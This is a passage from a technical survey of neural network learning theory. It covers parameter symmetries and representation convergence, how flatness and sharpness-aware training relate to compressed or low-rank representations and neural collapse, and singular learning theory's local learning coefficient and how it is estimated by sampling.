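E‖ε‖² · E‖h‖² + E‖z‖² · E‖W₂ᵀε‖²,

where ε is the label noise, z the encoded input and h the hidden activation. The first layer can undo any invertible encoding, so the same choices of h remain available. The encoding then affects the term only through the average squared length of z. Changing this number changes the scale of the best h but not its geometry.

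The proof makes the narrow assumption that an invertible matrix relates the two encodings of the data, so that neither loses information. A caption, however, omits most of what is in a photograph. The theorem fails if weight decay, rather than noise, selects the solution, because the solution with the smallest weights depends on the encoding. Weight decay is common in large models, so the mechanism may be weaker there. Ziyin and colleagues found that layers of two large vision transformers resembled each other, but other explanations would also account for this.

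One proposed reason for representations to converge is that hard tasks leave few possible solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that a task can restrict the function without restricting how a network implements it. They proved that a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer can keep its function while its similarity matrix correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference matrix. The proof applies when the comparison uses few inputs relative to their dimension. This freedom need not shrink as tasks get harder if models also get larger. Convergence therefore also requires something that selects among implementations, such as a preference for small weights.

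The evidence for convergence has weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that greater width or depth can raise similarity scores on its own. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores obtained after randomly permuting the data. Most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. Representations still matched in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to a nearest-neighbor measure.

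Similarity scores can also be too low. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), using a single caption per image adds noise that reduces the measured similarity between vision and language models. But the theorem for linear networks predicts that representations have the same distances up to scale, as well as the same neighbors. The convergence that remains after calibration is weaker than the theorem predicts, so it gives little support to the proposed mechanism.

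### Adding and removing symmetries

To test whether symmetry is a cause, researchers have added symmetries to models or removed them. Ziyin added one to linear regression by writing each coefficient as a product of two weights, which leaves the available functions unchanged. Ordinary regression did not produce sparse solutions at any step size, but the new version did at large step sizes. The factored identity network provides a similar test, because flipping the signs of both factors leaves its collapsed solution unchanged. In these small models, the choice of parameters affects which solution SGD finds.

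*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on a deep network's representation. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 shows neural collapse, in which late layers give nearly the same activations to all images of a class. When the researchers removed the network's symmetries, images of the same class kept clearly different activations. The researchers conclude that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry.

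That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because removing symmetries can change the effect of weight decay. One simple method, which Ziyin suggests, adds a small fixed random number to every weight. The loss of the two-weight network becomes

((a + β₁)(b + β₂) − 1)² + γ(a² + b²).

If we write u = a + β₁ and v = b + β₂, the first term is again (uv − 1)², but weight decay now pulls u and v towards β₁ and β₂ instead of zero. Without weight decay, the method would only move the starting point. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) presents a more general method, which also separates symmetries from weight decay to keep training out of low-capacity solutions. The ResNet result may therefore reflect the combination of symmetry and weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues attribute neural collapse to symmetry together with regularization, and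 acknowledge that it could also arise in other ways.

Architectural changes have side effects too. Ziyin found that strong noise gave low-rank solutions in a matrix factorization, and that the solutions stayed at full rank after adding a residual connection, which removes the rotation symmetry. But a residual connection also passes the input through even when the weights are zero, which could explain the full rank by itself.

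Lim and Putterman (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, found that reducing symmetries, for instance by fixing some weights before training, made networks linearly connected without alignment and made Bayesian training faster and more effective. Fixing weights also removes trainable parameters, which changes the solution set. If such a network learned a different representation, the missing symmetry would be only one possible reason.

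## Do flat solutions have different representations from sharp ones?

Low sharpness limits how strongly a network can respond to small changes in its input, and training methods designed to find flat solutions tend to confine hidden activations to fewer directions. But two networks can differ greatly in sharpness even when their representations differ only in scale.

### How flatness became linked to generalization

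Researchers first studied flatness to predict generalization, meaning how well a network does on new data. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network at a flat minimum is less likely to overfit because its weights can be specified less precisely, which makes it a simpler model. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues linked the poorer test accuracy of networks trained with large batches to the sharpness of their minima. According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), Jiang and colleagues then found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization across many small image classifiers, although critics objected that the study's method could hide failures.

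Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing justifies the usual assumption that the test loss is a copy of the training loss, shifted sideways. Such a shift would raise the loss a little in a wide valley and a lot in a narrow one. The two-weight network shows how the assumption can fail. If new data require an output of 1.1 instead of 1, the test loss is (ab − 1.1)², which equals 0.01 at every solution, flat or sharp. The valley moves by about 0.07 at the flat solution (1, 1) but only 0.025 at the sharp solution (4, ¼), and the smaller shift makes up for the steeper sides.

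### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that any ReLU network has an equivalent network at an arbitrarily sharper minimum. In the simplest case, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) raises the curvature eightfold. The hidden activation changes from x to 4x, which multiplies every entry of the similarity matrix by 16. A comparison that ignores overall scale would find no difference between the two representations.

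In wider networks, rescaling can also change the shape of the representation. Suppose two inputs give the activations (1, 1) and (0, 2) in a layer of two ReLU neurons, so the angle between them is 45°. If we multiply the second neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activations become (1, 10) and (0, 20), which are only about 6° apart. The network still computes the same function, so the function alone doesn't determine the sharpness or the geometry of the hidden layer.

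### Measures that ignore rescaling

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed one repair, adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, a 1% change in the weight a changes the output by 1%, wherever the solution lies on the curve. For small random perturbations, adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of w² ∂²L/∂w² over all weights w. Petzka and colleagues proposed a related measure for a single layer, which combines the layer's curvature with the size of its weights. They call it relative flatness, but high values mean a sharp solution, so it is called relative sharpness below. A third repair, used by Dong and Cheng, is to measure curvature after merging equivalent settings.

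| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 4 | 32.1 |
| Adaptive sharpness, up to a constant | 4 | 4 |
| Relative sharpness of the last layer | 2 | 2 |
| Curvature after merging equivalent settings | 2 | 2 |

Adaptive sharpness does not reliably predict test error in large modern networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularization and data augmentation. The rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, where a negative value means that sharper networks made fewer errors. Across their wider experiments, which included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to test error. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike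 the training data.

Another problem is that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, and its curvature falls too. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the network's output z is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.105 at z = 2 and 0.00005 at z = 10, though the predicted class is the same. Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version that first normalizes the outputs, but it did no better on the 56 transformers.

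da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute the poor results for transformers to symmetries that adaptive sharpness misses. In an attention head, these include rotations, which mix weights instead of only rescaling them. For example, a 45° rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Adaptive sharpness allows no change to the second weight before the rotation, because that weight is zero, but does allow one afterwards.

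Da Silva and colleagues propose an alternative, geodesic sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss within a given distance on the space of merged settings. The perturbations follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines on a curved space. Approximating these paths to first order recovers the older adaptive measures, so the correction comes from the higher-order terms. With those terms included, they found a stronger correlation with generalization in large vision and language transformers than any they knew of from earlier work. Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to how sharpness was measured rather than to the idea of flatness. But a correlation with generalization is not evidence about what the hidden layers represent.

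### What low sharpness guarantees

The link to representations rests on an inequality that Chen and colleagues extended from earlier work by Ma and Ying. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and everything after that depends only on Wx. If we change the input by a small vector δ, Wx changes by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weights has exactly the same effect, and the size of this weight change is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. So if small changes to the weights barely affect the output, small changes to the input cannot affect it much either:

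‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖.

Now let S be the quantity that label noise tends to reduce, the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to all the weights (half the sum of the curvatures at zero loss). Averaging the inequality over the n training inputs gives

(1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · √((1/n) Σ 1/‖x_i‖²) · √S.

The left-hand side is the maximum local sensitivity, the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change in its input, averaged over the training set. Chen and colleagues regard a low value as a sign of compression, since the network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs. They prove similar bounds for other measures:

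| Measure | What it describes | Does sharpness bound it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum local sensitivity | The largest stretch of a small input change | Yes |
| Local volumetric ratio | The change in volume of a small region of inputs | Yes, but loosely |
| Network versions of both | The same, summed over the inputs to every layer | Yes |
| Local dimensionality | How evenly the stretching is spread over directions | No |

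The volumetric ratio is the product of the stretch factors in all output directions. For a given sum of squares, this product is largest when the factors are equal, so a bound on the sum of squares also bounds the ratio. In practice the factors are very unequal, which makes the bound loose.

Local dimensionality equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the squared stretch factors, so it depends only on the ratios between the λs. Values of 4 and 4 give a dimensionality of 2, and so do values of 0.01 and 0.01, although the second network compresses its inputs far more. Values of 4 and 0.04 give about 1.02. Sharpness limits the size of the λs but not their ratios, so it does not bound local dimensionality.

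The bounds also depend on the size of the weights and activations, so a flatter solution need not be more compressed. The two-weight network shows this, with 1 as its training input:

| (a, b) | S | Maximum local sensitivity | Its bound | Network version | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, ¼) | 16.1 | 1 | 16.0 | 1.25 | 16.0 |
| (¼, 4) | 16.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 64.1 |

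The first measure depends only on the function, so it is the same at all three solutions. The network version also includes the output's sensitivity to the hidden activation, so it depends on the representation. The network version is lower at (4, ¼) than at the flattest solution, even though (4, ¼) is eight times as sharp.

These measures describe how the output responds to the input and the hidden layers, but they don't directly describe how the hidden activations are arranged. Chen and colleagues derive a separate bound for the last hidden layer. It divides by the smallest factor by which the last weight matrix stretches a vector. That factor is zero when the layer has more neurons than there are classes, so the bound gives no information about an ordinary ten-class image classifier with hundreds of neurons in that layer. The bound can apply to language models, whose vocabulary is usually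 larger than their hidden layers.

### How often flatness and compression occur together

Because the bounds are loose, Chen and colleagues tested whether sharpness and compression vary together. They trained the image network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, at several step sizes and batch sizes. After the networks had fitted the data, sharpness and local sensitivity fell together, and both were lower with larger step sizes or smaller batches. In runs with a batch size of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 training steps, but the volumetric ratio kept shrinking. Local dimensionality fell while the networks were fitting the data and then changed in ways that sharpness did not explain.

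They then trained 100 networks in each of three settings, varying the step size, batch size and random seed. The settings were VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the smaller LeNet on CIFAR-10, and a four-layer network on images of clothing. In all three, sharpness correlated positively with local sensitivity, the network version of local sensitivity, and the logarithm of the volumetric ratio. The correlation with local dimensionality was weaker. The bound on local sensitivity was sometimes a poor guide to local sensitivity, and the two correlated negatively in the clothing networks. The bound on the network version correlated positively with the network version in every setting.

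The relationship also appeared in 181 pretrained vision transformers after correcting both measures for scale, but the uncorrected measures were not correlated. Networks with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower local sensitivity multiplied by the size of the input. MobileViT models and two FastViT models were clear exceptions.

These experiments show that flatness often accompanies compression, but they don't establish that flatness causes it, because step size and batch size could affect each separately. On test images, sharpness rose during training while the volumetric ratio fell, so something other than flatness must also compress the representation.

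### Training for flatness

A better test of causation is to change the flatness deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

The radius ρ sets how far away that point is. To first order, SAM adds ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss on each batch, which penalizes places where the loss changes quickly.

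Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured how many independent directions a layer's activations occupy. Their feature rank is the number of principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance. In ResNet-18s trained on three image datasets, a larger ρ lowered the rank of an intermediate layer. A variant that targets adaptive sharpness had a similar effect on CIFAR-10:

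| Radius ρ | Test error | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 7.29% | 5,048 |
| 0.5 | 6.53% | 4,801 |
| 1 | 6.38% | 4,699 |
| 2 | 7.12% | 4,578 |
| 4 | 10.64% | 4,383 |

The rank kept falling even after the test error had begun to rise. In published ImageNet models, the reduction in rank ranged from small to large. Three quarters of the way through one large vision transformer, the rank was 595 with standard training and 314 with SAM. The one exception was MLP-Mixer, an architecture without attention, where the rank at the same depth was 301 with standard training and 477 with SAM.

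In a small ReLU network, the reason is fairly clear. For squared loss on one example, the size of the gradient is the residual times ‖∇f‖, and

‖∇f‖² = Σ hⱼ² + ‖x‖² Σ aⱼ²,

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and the second sum covers only active neurons. Reducing this quantity reduces the activations directly. Each SAM step therefore includes a push towards lower inputs for the active neurons, and a neuron whose input stays below zero falls silent. The researchers trained 100 neurons to imitate a network of three. SAM lowered the rank from 19 to 4, with a stricter threshold of 99.99% of the variance. At the largest radius, only 10 neurons were active on any training example. The weights grew larger as ρ increased, so SAM was not simply acting as weight decay.

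Larger networks can reach low rank in other ways. In one type of ResNet-18, SAM cut the share of active neurons in the last block from 100% to 77%, but this did not fully explain the fall in rank. In a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, the number of active neurons did not fall, and most of the reduction in rank came from the attention layers.

The low rank does not seem to be why SAM improves generalization. On the caption task, forcing the last layer through a narrow bottleneck changed image retrieval error from 23.3% to 22.7% and text retrieval error from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively.

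SAM causes low-rank features in these experiments, but not necessarily by finding flat solutions. Its push on the activations is strongest early in training, when the loss is high, so it may shape the representation long before the network reaches a flat solution. Separating this effect from that of flatness would require comparing equally flat solutions reached with and without SAM. The clearest evidence that flatness itself affects representations comes from the two-layer linear networks with label noise described earlier, where the flattest solutions all have the same similarity matrix.

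### Flatness without neural collapse

In the layer just before the output, the effects of flatness are easy to confuse with neural collapse, in which each class's activations cluster around their mean. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the feature rank in this layer fell to about 10, the number of classes, even without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate flatness from neural collapse using grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it generalizes. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. The activations began to cluster by class while the network was still memorizing, but relative sharpness stayed high until accuracy on new examples began to rise.

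They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded spread within classes and small distances between class means. The term suppressed neural collapse without changing test accuracy or relative sharpness, so a network can be flat and generalize without collapsing. However, the networks reached only about 78% accuracy because they were trained without data augmentation. With augmentation and a modified architecture, accuracy rose to 94%, but the term no longer prevented collapse at the same strength and made training unstable at ten times that strength. The result may therefore not extend to more accurate classifiers.

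In the other direction, Han and colleagues proved that collapse allows a network to become flat. Suppose there are k classes whose means lie at distance M from their common center, and the last layer's weights are λ times the vectors from the center to those means. For large λ, relative sharpness is at most about

λ²k³M⁴ exp(−λM²k/(k − 1)).

With ten classes and M = 1, this is about 1.5 at λ = 10 and 0.00009 at λ = 20. The representation is equally collapsed in both cases, and only the network's confidence has changed, because a larger λ lowers the cross-entropy loss. Continued training on a collapsed representation makes the solution flat, though collapse alone does not, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

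They also rewarded sharpness instead of penalizing it. When the reward lasted throughout training, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, compared with 78% without the reward. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it was about 38%, compared with 43%. When they instead removed the reward partway through training, relative sharpness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9 and accuracy recovered. They conclude that low relative sharpness is necessary for good generalization.

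The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. For cross-entropy, relative sharpness in the last layer is computed as

‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σ p_c²),

where W is the layer's weight matrix, φ the activation vector and p_c the probability given to class c. Han and colleagues fixed the length of φ and capped the size of W to keep training stable. Once W reaches the cap, the only way to increase sharpness is to make the predictions less certain, which works directly against the training loss. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from this conflict.

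Chen and colleagues found that relative sharpness correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the gap between training and test performance across their sets of 100 networks. Their results may differ from Han and colleagues' because the differences in sharpness were smaller. Han and colleagues forced sharpness up about a thousandfold, while Chen and colleagues compared networks that differed only in step size, batch size and seed. Extreme sharpness could be harmful even if ordinary differences have little effect. The two groups also used different losses. Chen and colleagues used squared loss, under which a network cannot become flatter simply by growing more confident.

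## How is degeneracy measured when curvature is not enough?

Curvature is zero both where the loss stays constant and where it rises only as a fourth power, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that Sumio Watanabe began developing in 2001, measures how many parameter settings near a solution are almost as good. It covers singular models, in which different parameters can give the same predictions or some directions have no curvature. Neural networks are usually singular.

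### The volume law

Take a solution θ* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the loss at θ* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so the solution is more degenerate. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ extra bits to specify a setting with half the error.

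This definition uses the expected loss over the whole data distribution, so flat directions that exist only because training data are scarce don't lower λ. The 26 flat directions in the ten-neuron tanh network trained on five examples are of this kind.

For the loss w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the near-optimal settings are those with |w| < √ε. They make up a fraction √ε of the interval, so λ = ½. For 100w² the fraction is ten times smaller, but this changes only c.

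The loss x⁴y² is zero on the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Near x = 0, with y about 1, the loss is below ε when |x| < ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. Near y = 0, with x about 1, it is below ε when |y| < √ε, so λ = ½. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the fractions of nearby parameters with loss below ε are about 0.1 and 0.01, and the ratio between them grows as ε shrinks. Where the lines cross, λ is ¼ because the wider strip contains most of the low-loss volume when ε is small.

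When its target is 0, the two-weight network has the loss a²b². This loss is also zero on two lines, but the strips around them are equally wide. The loss is below ε where |ab| < √ε, which covers a fraction √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) of the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. Where the lines cross, λ is still ½, but m rises to 2.

| Loss | Place | λ | m | Fraction at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Fraction at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
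| a² + b² | origin | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 |
| w² | origin | ½ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| x⁴y² | near x = 0 | ¼ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x⁴y² | near y = 0 | ½ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| a²b² | crossing | ½ | 2 | 0.056 | 0.001 |

To find λ exactly, mathematicians look for coordinates u in which the loss is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a product of powers u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is how many of them tie for smallest. The loss x⁴y² already has this form, and its numbers are ¼ and ½, so λ = ¼. For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a neural network is usually intractable.

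### Which solutions λ can tell apart

On the curve ab = 1, the loss rises quadratically in one direction at every point, so λ is ½ and m is 1 everywhere. The valley is about 2.8 times narrower at (4, ¼) than at (1, 1), but this affects only c.

More generally, Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss can alter λ. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to the symmetry between the query and key matrices of an attention head. This invariance makes λ a better measure than curvature of how much a network has to specify, but it also means λ can't rank representations on the same symmetry orbit.

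Solutions that no symmetry connects can have different values of λ even if they compute the same function. Consider a linear network f(x) = VSx with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, whose target is always zero. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, its loss is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of VS. Here are three solutions:

| Hidden layer | Output weights | Entry of the similarity matrix for inputs x and x′ | λ |
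|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both inputs | All zero | x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ | 2 |
| Copies only x₂ | Read only the silent neuron | x₂x₂′ | 3/2 |
| Silent | All zero | 0 | 3/2 |

Near the top-row solution, the loss rises quadratically in all four output weights, which gives λ = 4/2. Near the middle-row solution, it rises in only three independent directions. At the silent solution, every second derivative is zero, and λ comes from Varadarajan and colleagues' formula. The solution that copies both inputs therefore ranks last by λ, and the other two tie.

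### Exact values and bounds

The formula also shows how λ depends on the target. Varadarajan and colleagues studied a simplified attention model in which only the query and key matrices are trained. If these matrices are 10 × 4, they have 80 parameters. In a regular (nonsingular) model, λ is half the number of parameters, which would be 40 here. In the attention model, λ is 32 when the target product has rank 4, 25.5 when it has rank 2, and 18 when the product is zero. These values hold where the unused columns of both matrices are zero. The paper does not compute λ at solutions whose unused columns are nonzero but cancel.

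A formula that Aoyagi published in 2024 also gives exact values of λ for deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues used it to show that λ decreases with depth in randomly chosen networks, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound and explains it by analogy with shopping. Suppose ten tanh neurons without biases should output zero for every input x. We can expand their output in powers of x:

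Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) = x Σ aᵢbᵢ − (x³/3) Σ aᵢbᵢ³ + …

Every coefficient must be zero. The bound on 2λ is the number of coefficients that can be counted before the incoming weights run out, where the coefficient of x uses 1 weight, that of x³ uses 3, and so on. Here there are 10 incoming weights. The coefficients of x, x³ and x⁵ use 9 of them, and the last one covers a seventh of the x⁷ coefficient, so the bound is 3 + 1/7. This means λ is at most about 1.57 when all the weights are zero, whereas a regular model with 20 parameters would have λ = 10. The bound equals the exact value known from earlier work for networks with a single input, but it can be too high for networks with several.

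### Why Bayesian learning comes to favor low λ

A Bayesian learner weighs parameter settings by their prior plausibility and their fit to the data, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. The share of it that falls near a solution θ* is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the local free energy. Watanabe's theorem gives its value for n examples:

F = nL_n(θ*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded.

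Here L_n is the average loss on the data, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The term λ ln n comes from the volume law. With n examples, the learner can't reliably distinguish the best setting from others whose expected loss is within about 1/n of the best setting's. These settings occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), which shrinks more slowly as n grows if the solution is more degenerate, meaning it has a smaller λ.

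When two solutions have equal loss, the ratio of their posterior shares therefore grows as n raised to the difference between their λs. In the network that should output zero, the solutions with λ = 3/2 gain on the one with λ = 2 in proportion to √n, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 multiplies their advantage by ten. On the curve ab = 1, more data do not change the relative weights of the solutions. With a uniform prior, the posterior gives equal weight to equal ranges of ln a, as isotropic noise did.

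With limited data, the posterior can also favor a more degenerate solution, one with lower λ, over one that fits slightly better. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. Ignoring the bounded terms, the posterior favors the lower-loss solution only once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples.

The theorem requires the model to depend analytically on its parameters, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the prior must be positive at the solution. The simplest version also assumes that the model can represent the true data distribution exactly, but it is enough that all optimal settings give the same predictions and that the loss varies only to a limited extent between examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this weaker condition is for real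 data. The local formula also requires that no equally good setting near θ* has a lower λ.

A low λ also does not mean that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. With squared loss, λ is ½ if the target is the identity but only 1/16 if it is the lookup table, because small changes to w near zero barely affect the output. So the preference for low λ depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions. The theorem also concerns Bayesian learning, and whether SGD shares the preference is a separate question.

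### Estimating λ by sampling

For large networks, researchers estimate λ from the average loss around a solution. Suppose we sample settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss. If the volume within an extra loss ε grows as ε^λ, the average extra loss is

∫ ε^λ e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ − 1) e^(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ).

Multiplying by nβ gives λ. Each direction with quadratic growth contributes ½, however steep it is, and a direction with fourth-power growth contributes ¼. The estimator that Lau and colleagues use is therefore

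λ̂ = nβ(average of L_n over the samples − L_n(θ*)).

A theorem by Watanabe justifies setting β = 1/ln n as n grows. To keep the samples near θ*, Lau and colleagues add a pull towards it, so that the sampling probability is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²).

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added random noise. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, moves slightly towards θ*, and adds noise scaled to the step size. They discard the first part of each run.

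The strength of the pull, γ, has to strike a balance. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a region wide enough to capture the volume around the minimum but not so wide that it includes neighboring minima. Too strong a pull also makes the estimate depend on curvature again. A direction with curvature h then contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of ½. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models because the theoretical value of β was unstable in their setting. With these settings, the estimate on the curve ab = 1 would be about 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.38 at (4, ¼), although λ is ½ at both. So an estimate can rank solutions that λ itself can't.

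This makes some comparisons between networks harder to interpret. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. These settings may have led training to more degenerate solutions. But larger steps and smaller batches also reduce curvature, which could lower the estimate without changing λ.

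### How reliable the estimates are

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects numerical errors. In a small ReLU network, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates also matched Aoyagi's values for random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all solutions, while Furman and Lau measured λ at a randomly chosen one. They expected the two values to be close but could not be sure.

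Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions of deep linear networks whose local λ they could compute exactly. Some had the lowest possible λ, and others were less degenerate. They tested five samplers:

- All five could be accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, many of its runs diverged.
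- Two versions that adapt the step size for each parameter, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking solutions by λ.
- Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at the others. The adaptive versions overestimated it at the less degenerate ones.

The bias depends on how degenerate the solution is, so it may not cancel out when researchers compare two solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version of SGLD, partly because it fails visibly when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. The test of the less degenerate solutions used networks of only about 10,000 parameters, because finding the exact λ of such solutions takes too much computation in larger networks.

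There is no proof that these samplers work. Existing guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit when N is at least 2. Far from a solution, a single step can then overshoot by more than the distance it was meant to cover. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that pulling the samples towards θ* leaves λ unchanged for suitable values of γ.

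Estimates of λ can be negative, although λ can't be. This happens when the sampler finds settings with lower loss than θ*, often because training had not reached a minimum. Levine points out that the definition of λ fails at a saddle. The loss decreases in some directions from a saddle, so the volume of settings below the allowed loss doesn't shrink to zero. The estimator still returns a number there, but it's not clear what that number measures.

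*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. Its method needs few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data. The method can also handle networks far from a minimum, because it measures how much the network's predictions change instead of how much the loss rises. But unlike λ, this volume changes when the weights are rescaled.

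### Degeneracy and compression

If many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, we should need fewer bits to store one of them. Urdshals and colleagues proved a version of this for data whose distribution the model can represent exactly. A sender first transmits the model's parameters to limited precision, then the data, encoded using the model's predictions. The message is longer than one from an ideal code based on the true distribution by λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n, up to a bounded term. This is the same penalty as in the free energy.

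They also give a less formal argument about rounding. For a network with p parameters, keeping the extra loss below ε should take about

(λ/p) log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter. The argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of near-optimal settings, but it doesn't check that the cell fits inside.

The formula does not fit the curve ab = 1. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it gives about 3.3 bits per weight, or a grid spacing of about 0.1. But the valley at (1, 1) is only 0.014 wide, and rounding errors of 0.05 in both weights can raise the loss to about 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A total of 6.6 bits would be enough only if we fixed a at 1 and used them all for b, which rounding each weight separately does not do.

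Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints during training, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of at least 0.98. But both quantities rise during training, and the number of levels shows a similar pattern when plotted against the training step, so the correlation may partly reflect this shared trend.

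Other ways of compressing the models gave less consistent results. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations mostly produced the expected pattern, but in the largest model, compressibility levelled off late in training while the estimated λ kept rising. Removing random attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

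## Does gradient descent choose the solutions that random or Bayesian sampling would choose?

If we drew a network's weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data, each kind of solution would turn up in proportion to the volume of parameter space it fills. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that do well on new data fill much more of this space than solutions that do badly, so almost any method that reaches low training loss will find a good one. If this is right, the geometry of the solution set mostly explains which solutions gradient descent finds, and the details of the algorithm matter little.

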